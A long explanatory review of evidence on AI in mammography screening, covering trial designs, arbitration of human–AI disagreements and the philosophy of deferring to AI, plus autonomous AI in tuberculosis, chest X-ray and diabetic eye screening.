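The paired design gives such precise results because cancers that both methods find can't contribute to the difference between them, so only the 42 found by just one method matter. The confidence interval for AI alone runs from 7% fewer cancers than two radiologists to 4% more. If the totals of 246 for AI and 250 for the radiologists had come from separate groups of women, the interval would have run from about 17% fewer to 17% more. The AI would then have failed the researchers' non-inferiority test, which allowed a shortfall of 15%, or 37 cancers. They chose that margin because it was the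 gap in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists in an earlier study.

"AI alone" is also a misleading name, because two radiologists still discussed every case the AI flagged. They recalled 861 of those 3,162 women. If the AI's verdict had been final, the hospital would have recalled 5.7% of all the women instead of 1.5%. The study therefore provides evidence about relying blindly on the AI's all-clears, which 94% of women received, but not on its recalls. Sossavi and colleagues' review obscures this distinction by listing the study as having no consensus step.

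The discussion also makes the AI's result less certain. The radiologists in it could see the AI's marks and knew how their colleagues had voted. Dembrower and colleagues think this counted against the AI, because radiologists were less willing to recall a woman when two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. But it may also have helped the AI in the 227 shared cases, where the radiologists knew that a colleague had been suspicious too. They might not have recalled some of those women if the AI alone had flagged them.

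The study's largest gap is that its follow-up can't show how many interval cancers there would have been if the AI had been the only first reader, because all the women had the same three readings. The study also excluded women with breast implants or a history of breast cancer.

When Dembrower and colleagues paired one radiologist with the AI, they always used the first radiologist's assessment. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, tested whether it matters which radiologist the AI replaces. They simulated three ways of using Lunit's AI on 249,402 past screening examinations from southern Denmark, each of which two radiologists had read separately.

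| Simulated arrangement | Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | Reduction in human readings |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no AI | 6.03 | – |
| AI replaces the first reader | 6.09 | 48.8% |
| AI replaces the second reader | 5.91 | 48.7% |
| AI decides the lowest- and highest-scoring cases | 6.14 | 49.7% |

Replacing the first reader with AI did not significantly change sensitivity, but replacing the second reader with the same AI at the same cut-off lowered it by about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly 30 of the 2,033 cancers in the data. The results differed because the second readers in this region were more experienced and more accurate. One radiologist plus AI can therefore be better or worse than double reading, depending on the radiologist.

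The arrangement in the bottom row of the table involves blind reliance on the AI for half of the examinations, since radiologists read only the middle half. It had the highest sensitivity of the three arrangements and was the only one that reduced the number of cases going to arbitration.

There are good reasons to treat these results as provisional. Elhakim and colleagues chose the AI's cut-offs using the same examinations on which they tested it, which overstates its accuracy. When the AI and the remaining radiologist disagreed about a case that had never gone to arbitration, they simulated an arbiter as accurate as the real ones. In all three arrangements, the AI did worse than the radiologists on cancers that the original screening had found and better on those that became interval cancers. The simulation counts an interval cancer as found if the AI's result would have led to the woman's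 recall, even though the AI may have flagged the wrong spot, as with Google's system.

### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

PRAIM, a study of 12 German screening sites, is much larger than either Swedish study and closer to everyday practice, but it is harder to interpret. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Germany, and each could choose whether to use AI software from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used the software.

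The AI advised radiologists in two ways. It labelled the least suspicious 57% of examinations "normal". If a radiologist cleared one of the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. This design should reduce automation bias, because the radiologist made a judgement before seeing the warning.

The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues' claim that these cancers would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong, since a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them.

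The main difficulty is that the radiologists' choice of software determined which group each woman was in. Some radiologists used the AI software to work quickly through the examinations it labelled "normal", then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining difficult images. As a result, more of the suspicious cases ended up in the group without AI. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the pair of radiologists and whether the AI had labelled the examination normal.

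| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The published result, 17.6% more cancers detected with no increase in recalls, comes from the adjusted figures. In the raw counts, the AI group had only slightly more cancers detected and clearly more recalls. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways. In one test, they used a sham intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of only 0.8%. If radiologists also kept the most worrying of the suspicious cases for their old software, the adjusted figures may understate the AI's benefit. But the correction is so large that PRAIM is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial of the same size.

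The extra cancers in PRAIM also differed from those in MASAI. More than half were in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM. It will take two to three years of follow-up to find out whether interval cancers fell.

Studies elsewhere have also reported higher detection when radiologists use AI support. Ciurescu and colleagues include AI-STREAM, a study from South Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. With AI support, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, without a significant change in recalls. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI-assisted reading, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists' reading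 workload fell by a third. The Danish study did not use random assignment, so its figures could partly reflect other differences between the women, radiologists or equipment.

Ciurescu and colleagues combined the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and found a 13% higher detection rate with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 17% lower to 55% higher. They advise against using the figure because the three trials were designed to answer different questions. The combined figure also mixes an AI that reads in place of a radiologist with one that helps a radiologist read.

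### Has any randomised trial left mammograms unread?

No randomised trial completed by the end of 2025 had tested screening without a human reader. Ciurescu and colleagues' review included eight studies that compared AI-supported reading with ordinary reading. Only one of them, MASAI, was randomised, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram in it. The trial supports using one reader instead of two for most women, but its interval cancer result doesn't prove that radiologists can safely stop reading low-scoring mammograms.

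The studies do give some idea of how that step would affect workload and cancer detection. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 30,464 of those in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues report that radiologists found six cancers among them, about one for every 5,000 mammograms read. Leaving these mammograms to the AI alone would have avoided about two-thirds of the remaining human readings and missed six of the 244 cancers found at screening.

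PRAIM had similar results. Of the 1,679 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group, 20 were in the 154,891 examinations that the software had labelled "normal". Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women after examinations with this label, nearly all of them unnecessarily. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read.

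Both counts may be too low, because the radiologists knew that the AI had rated these women low-risk. In PRAIM, they typically spent 16 seconds on an examination labelled "normal" and 30 seconds on one without a label. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software rated as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. The label may have made radiologists less careful, or they may have kept the harder cases for their old software. With so few cancers, chance could also explain much of the difference.

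Researchers don't need a randomised trial to estimate how many cancers a screening programme would stop finding if radiologists no longer checked the women the AI cleared. They can run the software alongside ordinary screening and count the cancers that radiologists find among the women it would have cleared. Trials are essential when the AI advises radiologists, because nobody can predict how a radiologist will react to the advice, but if no radiologist looks, there is no reaction to study.

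But counting the lost cancers doesn't show how late doctors would diagnose them or how advanced they would be by then. Radiologists would also see only the more suspicious mammograms, and might recall more or fewer of those women than they do now. A woman who knows that no doctor has looked at her images might respond differently to a lump she finds later. Only a study that actually leaves mammograms unread by radiologists can measure these effects, and random assignment would show whether the AI caused them.

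MASAI's figures suggest that such a trial would need nearly four times as many women as MASAI had to have a good chance of passing the same 20% test. The six cancers among the AI group's low scorers come from the first 80,000 women, about three-quarters of the total, so they correspond to about eight in the full trial. Suppose no radiologist had read the low scorers' mammograms and all eight cancers had appeared before the next screen. The AI group would then have had 90 interval cancers instead of 82, still slightly fewer than the control group's 93. But the confidence interval would have extended to about 29% more interval cancers than in the control group, which would have failed the test.

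The UK's EDITH trial, which the government announced in February 2025, is meant to include about 700,000 women, which would be enough. Hernström and colleagues mention other randomised trials, using different screen-reading strategies, that were being planned or starting when they wrote. But these trials can test blind reliance only if some of the women in them get an all-clear that no radiologist has checked.

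## What should happen when the human and the AI disagree about a patient?

When an AI replaces one of two radiologists, someone still has to settle the cases where it disagrees with the remaining radiologist. Several studies have simulated these decisions by assuming what arbiters would choose. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (March 2026), Lucy Warren and colleagues asked real arbiters to settle the cases.

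One study used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres to compare ordinary double reading with a version in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. Working in pairs, 22 NHS readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two versions. They could see the first reader's opinion and either the second reader's or the AI's marks. The AI could not process the images of 8.7% of the women, including those with breast implants, so the results cover about 45,600 women.

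After arbitration, sensitivity over 39 months was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers. Specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% with two human readers. The AI version was non-inferior on both measures, using a margin of five percentage points. But the arbiters rejected most of the early warnings that the AI added. The table shows the share of cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged, and the share still recalled after arbitration.

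| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screen | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Before the next screen | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screen | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Of the 371 cancers that doctors found after the original screen, a human and the AI together flagged 124, and two humans flagged 51. After arbitration, the totals were 31 and 21.

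Using the AI also halved the number of initial readings but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and rose by 22% at the other, which arbitrated every proposed recall.

Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that assumption directly to their published counts gives about 34%. Some time would still be saved unless an arbitration took about 25 times as long as a reading.

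### Were the arbiters wrong to overrule the AI?

The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were diagnosed with it within 39 months. They also overruled it on 2,307 women in neither group, sparing about 25 women an unnecessary recall for each correct flag they rejected. This table groups the AI's flags by what later happened to the women. The first two totals are calculated from percentages in the paper.

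| Women the AI flagged | Total | Overruled by arbiters | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screen | 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer found | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbiters rejected the AI's flags about as often for women with a later cancer as for women with none. They were good at removing false alarms because they rejected most flags that no other reader had supported, but they showed little sign of being able to pick out the early cancers among those flags. The low figure in the top row partly results from the study's design, since human readers had already spotted those cancers in the original screening.

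The 93 rejected flags should not all count as missed opportunities, because the AI can correctly flag a woman as having cancer but mark the wrong place. Experts had recorded the cancer's true position for 84 of the 93 women. Among those 84, the AI did not mark the cancer in 36, marked only the cancer in 24, marked the cancer and other areas in 20, and marked only one of two or more cancers in four.

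Recalling a woman because of a harmless spot might not have led doctors to the tumour elsewhere in her breasts. If the arbiters had upheld only the 48 flags that marked a cancer, final sensitivity would have been about 56%, or 62% if they had upheld all 93. Even 56% is optimistic, because some of those tumours would have been too small for doctors to confirm at the time. To reach 56% without recalling many more healthy women, the arbiters would have had to pick out those 48 flags from the 2,400 they rejected.

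The AI showed the arbiters boxes around suspicious areas but not its scores, so a mark that barely passed the cut-off looked the same as one far above it. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version. The AI doesn't use earlier images, but the arbiters did, and they may have dismissed slow-growing cancers because the images looked unchanged.

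### Does it matter who raised the alarm?

The arbiters in the London study knew which opinion came from the AI, and evidence from Sweden suggests that knowing this can affect a decision. In the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists discussed every woman flagged by the AI or by either of two radiologists. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, a later analysis covered 54,991 women, of whom the radiologists discussed 5,489 and recalled 1,348. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the recall rate and positive predictive value for each combination of flags. The table converts these into numbers per 1,000 women flagged.

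| Who flagged the woman | Recalled | Recalled and had cancer | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 142 | 5 | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 572 | 14 | 2.5% |
| AI only | 46 | 10 | 22% |
| AI and one radiologist | 386 | 97 | 25% |
| All three | 826 | 282 | 34.2% |

Radiologists recalled women about three times as often when one colleague had flagged them as when only the AI had. Yet the flags from the AI alone led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. The radiologists may have required stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags. But the researchers acknowledge that the AI may also flag signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, which would lower the recall rate even if radiologists didn't distrust the AI. Follow-up of the women who were not recalled should show how many cancers the radiologists missed.

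Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how radiologists react to a first reader's marks. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. These radiologists saw marks made by either an AI or one of five other radiologists, then made the final decision. The researchers randomly chose whether the AI or a radiologist read first and whether the second reader would know which.

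Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from the AI rather than a radiologist. They corrected more mistakes when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a colleague (19.1%) than when they didn't (13.6%). However, they rejected 13 correct cancer flags, all from the AI. Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers didn't remove enough of them.

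These results don't prove that radiologists judge machines more harshly than people, since the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Some of its marks were on tissue that looked normal to experts. The results do complicate the earlier evidence on automation bias, in which radiologists followed wrong advice too readily. Radiologists who know that an AI raises many false alarms may become sceptical of it and dismiss its correct warnings too.

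Such influences also affect human double reading. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) analysed 83,265 examinations in north-east Scotland, where second readers could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less.

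De Vries and colleagues found no significant link between how often a pair of readers agreed and how many cancers the pair found, but they had no data on interval cancers. Their results suggest that some human disagreements never reach arbitration because the junior reader has already given way. An AI that reads without seeing the first opinion can't defer to it, so some of the extra arbitrations it causes may involve cases where one human would have deferred to the other without the evidence settling the question.

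### Defer, overrule or ask another doctor?

Philosophers have debated three ways to resolve a disagreement between a clinician and an AI: deferring to the AI, letting the clinician overrule it, and asking a second doctor. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that none of them works as a rule for every case. A narrower question is how well each works when the clinician and the AI are equally accurate.

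Pozzi and colleagues discuss Grote and Berens's argument for deferring to the AI. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and an AI that disagree about a skin lesion with similar confidence. Deferring to the AI seems reasonable to them because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But if the two are equally accurate, the AI's accuracy already reflects whatever it gained from those experts, and the dermatologist matches it. Treating that gain as a further reason to defer would count it twice.

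Always deferring to the AI also makes the clinician's reading pointless, because the service would get the same results with less work by using the AI alone.

Laws and professional guidelines widely support letting the clinician overrule the AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that these documents say people must be able to overrule an AI without saying when they should. If clinicians overrule the AI every time they disagree with it, its reading is pointless. Clinicians who overrule it selectively will be more accurate than either they or the AI would be alone only if they settle more than half of the disagreements correctly. In the experiments described earlier, people who saw AI advice settled just 52% correctly.

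Pozzi and colleagues warn against overruling an AI, citing the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, in which five people were seriously injured after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that little similar harm has been documented in medicine, and a single accident can't show how often overriding a machine helps. The better argument for giving the clinician the final decision in a tie is that a clinician can give the patient reasons for it and take responsibility for it, though this doesn't make the decision more likely to be right.

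Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another doctor must give an opinion if the AI contradicts the doctor's initial diagnosis. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility in a way that a doctor and an AI can't. Their rule is also the only one of the three that brings in new information to settle the disagreement, though their argument doesn't depend on this.

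One objection to asking a colleague to settle the disagreement is that there isn't always time. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely. Waiting for a colleague could delay urgent treatment, and the colleague might suggest a third option. Neither problem is serious in breast screening, where a few days' delay matters much less and the colleague only has to decide whether to recall the patient.

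Another objection is that the rule ignores cases in which the doctor and the AI agree but are both wrong. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, argue that a doctor should bear the same burden of proof whether the AI agrees or disagrees. Pozzi and colleagues likewise call it unwarranted to demand an explanation only after a disagreement.

This objection leaves out how informative agreement can be. The two independent readers in the earlier example, each right 80% of the time, are right in 94% of the cases where they agree. If a service can afford a second doctor for only some patients, the disputed cases are the obvious ones to choose. Agreement is less reassuring when the readers tend to make the same mistakes. If each is still right 80% of the time but they disagree on only 10% of cases, they are right in 83% of the cases where they agree.

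The rule also depends on the second doctor judging the case fairly, and the Swedish results suggest that doctors may give more weight to a colleague's suspicion than to an AI's. A service could guard against this by hiding which opinion came from the AI, but the source is useful information if the AI and the radiologists make different kinds of mistakes. Sossavi and colleagues' second readers corrected more errors when they knew the source. As a compromise, the second doctor could record an opinion before learning which of the earlier ones came from the AI.

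The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions matters too. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, worry that doctors will look at the AI's diagnosis first and work backwards to one that matches, so that no disagreement arises. They suggest designing the software to respond only to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

### Equal accuracy and a single patient

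Philosophers call people who are equally well placed to judge a question "epistemic peers". Mishra's Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, applies the debate about peers to clinicians and AI. He treats an AI as a peer if it is as accurate as the clinician, because it is hard to tell whether it reasons as well.

According to the "equal weight" view, peers who disagree should split the difference. If a clinician puts the chance of disease at 30% and the AI puts it at 70%, the clinician should move to 50%. According to the "steadfast" view, a clinician who disagrees with a peer can reasonably keep their original opinion. One version allows this only if the clinician reasoned correctly from the evidence and the peer didn't, but as Mishra points out, the clinician can't tell which of them did. Splitting the difference doesn't help either when each side has given only a yes or a no, because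 the clinician is left with no opinion when the patient still needs a decision.

Bayes' theorem gives a more precise answer. Suppose a clinician thinks a patient has a 30% chance of disease, and an AI with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity returns a positive result. A positive result is 16 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it (80% divided by 5%). The clinician's odds of 3 to 7 therefore become 48 to 7, or a probability of 87%. After a negative result, the probability would fall to about 8%.

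Mishra objects that this calculation ignores how good the clinician is. Three clinicians with different records who all start at 30% would end up at the same figure. This is a problem if some of them misjudge probabilities. But if each clinician is right about 30% of the time when giving a patient a 30% chance of having the disease, their estimates mean the same thing, whatever their overall records. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the AI's errors as independent of the clinician's. If both tend to be misled by the same images, the clinician should change the estimate by less.

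Two equally accurate readers aren't always equally likely to be right when they disagree. In the earlier screening example, about 98% of the women the two readers disagreed about were healthy, so the reader who cleared the woman was nearly always right. A programme might still recall her even though she is probably healthy, because a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary recall.

A clinician should sometimes defer more to the AI that is less accurate overall. Mishra imagines two AIs that are both more accurate than a clinician. The first is right whenever the clinician is, and in some other cases too. The second is more accurate than the first but sometimes wrong when the clinician is right. The clinician should defer completely to the first AI but only partly to the second.

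When a clinician and an AI are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements. The clinician needs to know which kinds of disputed case each of them gets right.

### What could break the tie?

The kind of abnormality can help a lot in judging whether to believe the AI. Sossavi and colleagues checked which of their AI's 420 marks were on cancers. The last column is calculated from their counts.

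| What the AI had marked | Marks | On a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 121 | 92 (76%) |
| Distortion | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Fine calcium deposits | 121 | 16 (13%) |
| Asymmetry or denser area | 102 | 3 (3%) |
| Coarse calcium deposits | 33 | 0 |
| Nothing visibly abnormal | 23 | 0 |

An arbiter who knew this record would have good reason to side with the AI about a mass and to doubt it about coarse calcium deposits. The percentages would be much lower in ordinary screening, where far fewer women have cancer, and another AI might have different weaknesses. Still, 12 of the 21 London arbiters who answered a survey also said Google's AI flagged calcium deposits too readily. A screening service could compile such a table from its own arbitrations and include the cancers that each human reader tends to miss.

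The equipment may also affect how reliable the AI is. In the London study, sensitivity on Siemens machines was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI than with two human readers. That figure comes from only 35 cancers and could be due to chance, but fewer than 1% of the AI's training images came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. The service could reasonably give the AI's opinion less weight on Siemens images until it has more data.

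The AI's score for a suspicious area could also help. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, a 2021 study, used AI to score the suspicious areas on 2,257 mammograms that had led to recalls after double reading and arbitration. Dropping the areas with the lowest scores would have prevented about 600 unnecessary recalls (30%), but it would also have missed 17 more cancers, lowering sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. A low score is therefore evidence against a recall, but this study doesn't support cancelling a recall because of the score alone. It also tested only whether the AI could correct human false alarms, and didn't include women whom the AI had flagged and the radiologists had cleared.

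As in the "broken leg" cases described earlier, a radiologist may know something the AI doesn't, for example that a suspicious area has been there for years. But the London results are a reason not to treat an unchanged image as conclusive.

If none of this settles the disagreement, doctors can look for new evidence, such as an extra X-ray view or an ultrasound. Pozzi and colleagues stress that disagreement can be a useful sign of uncertainty and that clinicians don't always have to choose one side. In their blood clot example, the doctor could choose a short course of treatment as a compromise between the AI's recommendation and her own. Screening programmes also have intermediate options. Warren and colleagues mention offering some women an earlier follow-up or additional imaging.

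Women whose AI flags the London arbiters rejected would be candidates for an early follow-up exam. Excluding cancers found at the original screen, 3.4% of them were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, about four times the rate among all the women screened. The 3.4% includes women in whom the AI had marked the wrong spot, so a flag may identify a woman at higher risk even when it doesn't locate the tumour. Bringing back every woman with a rejected flag would mean examining about 30 women for each one with a later cancer.

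## Where is AI already allowed to decide without a human reading?

Health authorities already allow software results to stand without a human reading in tuberculosis screening, chest X-ray reporting, diabetic eye screening and the assessment of suspicious skin lesions. None of these permissions covers mammograms, but they show the conditions under which authorities have accepted AI without a human reader.

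The World Health Organization (WHO) advises health programmes on what to do, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the bodies that certify products for Europe's CE mark decide only whether a company may sell a product for a stated purpose. A hospital that buys an authorised product can still have a doctor read every image.

### Tuberculosis screening

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs. Screening programmes X-ray the chests of people at risk, and those with suspicious images then have a laboratory test of their sputum, the mucus they cough up. Many places that need this screening have too few people trained to read the X-rays. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, general practitioners and other staff without specific radiology training often read them instead.

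In 2021, WHO issued a conditional recommendation, based on low-certainty evidence, that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation covers both people who have not sought care and patients who come to a clinic with symptoms.

WHO's panel relied on three independent evaluations of three commercial products, and its members didn't know which brand was which. For each product, the reviewers chose the cut-off that found 90% of laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis cases. They then compared the product's specificity at that cut-off with that of people who had read X-rays in the same studies.

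| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| People who have not sought care: software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| People who have not sought care: human readers | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Patients with symptoms: software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Patients with symptoms: human readers | 89–96% | 36–63% |
| WHO's target for a screening test | over 90% | over 70% |

The panel concluded from the overlapping ranges that there was little difference between software and human readers. Overlap is weaker evidence than a non-inferiority test, because the ranges cover several places with very different patients and could overlap even if the software did worse than the human readers in every place. But the panel thought the comparison might understate the software's relative performance, because the human readers in the studies may have been more skilled than those in many clinics.

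The human readers were also a weak standard for comparison, since their specificity never reached WHO's target. If a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, software with 90% sensitivity finds 90 of those cases and misses 10. It also flags 3,366 people without the disease if its specificity is 66%, or 7,623 if its specificity is 23%. Even at 66% specificity, fewer than 3% of the people it flags have tuberculosis.

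That would be unacceptable if a flag led straight to months of antibiotics, but a flag leads to a sputum test. WHO's June 2025 announcement, reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), repeats that people who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before treatment. The 10 people the software misses get no such test unless something else prompts one.

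Another drawback, according to WHO's panel, is that the software looks only for tuberculosis. A person reading the same X-ray might notice a tumour. This matters more for patients with symptoms, because a patient whose cough isn't due to tuberculosis still needs to know what is causing it.

The recommendation is still in force, and still conditional, in WHO (2025), a guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses that occur with it. In June 2025, WHO announced its approval of six products after an independent evaluation, although it still doesn't recommend the software for children under 15. WHO's technical specification for manufacturers, *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*, explicitly covers software that "can replace an interpreting radiologist".

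People still supervise the software by choosing and adjusting its cut-off. WHO considers this essential because the same product at the same cut-off performed very differently from place to place. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how a project in Manila did this. The team started with a cut-off of 25, at which the software would have referred 35% of people for sputum tests, the same share that the project's radiologists had referred. Two weeks later the software was referring 37.5%, so the team raised the cut-off to 28.

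Eight months later, the project was referring 32.6% of people and finding tuberculosis in 4.9% of everyone it screened. The team raised the cut-off again, to 32. Referrals fell below 25%, and the share of people found to have tuberculosis fell to 4.2%, or seven fewer cases per 1,000 people, though the project was screening different people by then. Over the year it screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases. The number of people with tuberculosis who scored below the cut-off is unknown, because a score below it did not lead to a sputum test. The team chose its cut-offs partly to suit the number of tests it could manage, so the project's capacity partly determined how many cases the software would miss.

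### Chest X-rays that software reports as normal

ChestLink, developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has a much broader task. It looks for chest X-rays with no abnormality of any kind. When it is highly confident that it has found one, it issues the final report, and no radiologist sees the image. All other X-rays go to a radiologist as usual, so the software never decides alone that a patient is ill. According to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*, ChestLink might take over 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

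ChestLink received its CE mark in March 2022 as a Class IIb device, the European Union's second-highest risk class. The Swedish company Sectra finished buying ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. ChestLink still has the certification, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* quotes a description from the certificate that refers to a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting" and does not use the word "autonomous". The approval's validity was at first in some doubt because Oxipit had published the wrong document as proof. In Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a consultant who later saw the right document confirmed the approval but preferred to call the arrangement "partial autonomy", since radiologists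 still report every X-ray that the software does not clear.

European law sets no single accuracy figure that such software must reach, so the case for trusting it depends on the studies. In a press release, Oxipit (2022) reported that the software had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% in a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care chest X-rays from Oulu, and that it missed no critical findings. At those rates, it would wrongly clear two of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays and correctly clear 364 of every 1,000 normal ones.

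How much a doctor can trust one of the AI's reports depends on how many of the patients are ill. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 X-rays at two imaginary hospitals.

| | 20% of X-rays abnormal | 70% of X-rays abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays cleared | 2,912 | 1,092 |
| Abnormal X-rays cleared | 4 | 14 |
| Errors among the software's reports | 1 in 729 | 1 in 79 |
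| Share of all X-rays left unread | 29% | 11% |

The hospital with sicker patients would save less work and get less reliable reports. A result from primary care, where most people are fairly well, is therefore weak evidence of how the AI would perform in an emergency department.

The software reportedly missed no critical findings, but how reassuring that is depends on how many there were. If a study includes 300 and the software misses none, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. The Finnish figures also come from the company selling the product.

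The measured error rate also depends on how researchers decide which X-rays are abnormal. A UK evaluation described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* compared ChestLink with 82,761 existing clinical reports, which another program had sorted into categories. If the original clinician had missed something, ChestLink could be marked correct for missing it too. A Danish study of 1,529 patients, described in AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, used a better reference standard. Two specialist chest radiologists judged the X-rays without seeing the AI's results, and a third settled their disagreements.

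Before certification, ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites under supervision. It now gives radiology departments a daily summary of the cases it has reported on its own. A department could check the system by re-reading a sample of these cases to estimate the error rate, but most patients would still have a report that no human had verified.

When ChestLink wrongly clears an X-ray, the patient usually has some protection, because the doctor who ordered it can order more tests if the symptoms continue, though a normal report often leads doctors to stop looking for a cause.

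### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, and people often have no symptoms while it is still treatable. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis on its own. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery take two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy.

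In its authorisation letter, the FDA allows IDx-DR to be used only for adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. In its evidence summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the agency also restricts the product to one camera model and warns that it doesn't detect other eye diseases such as glaucoma.

The main trial enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never done so before and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images with a different camera, and three expert readers at a specialist centre graded them by majority vote. The performance thresholds in the summary were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

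The researchers could fully analyse the results of 819 people. The figures in the third column are calculated from the 89.5% specificity given in the summary.

| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| AI negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

About one in 23 people with a negative result had the disease. Such errors should be rarer in an ordinary doctor's practice, because the researchers deliberately recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy. Correcting for this recruitment changed the sensitivity only slightly, from 87.4% to 87.2%.

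*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports that the software exceeded all its targets, which is true of the estimates. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to about 82%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. If the FDA had required the whole interval to lie above the target, as researchers do with the margin in a non-inferiority test, the software would have failed on sensitivity.

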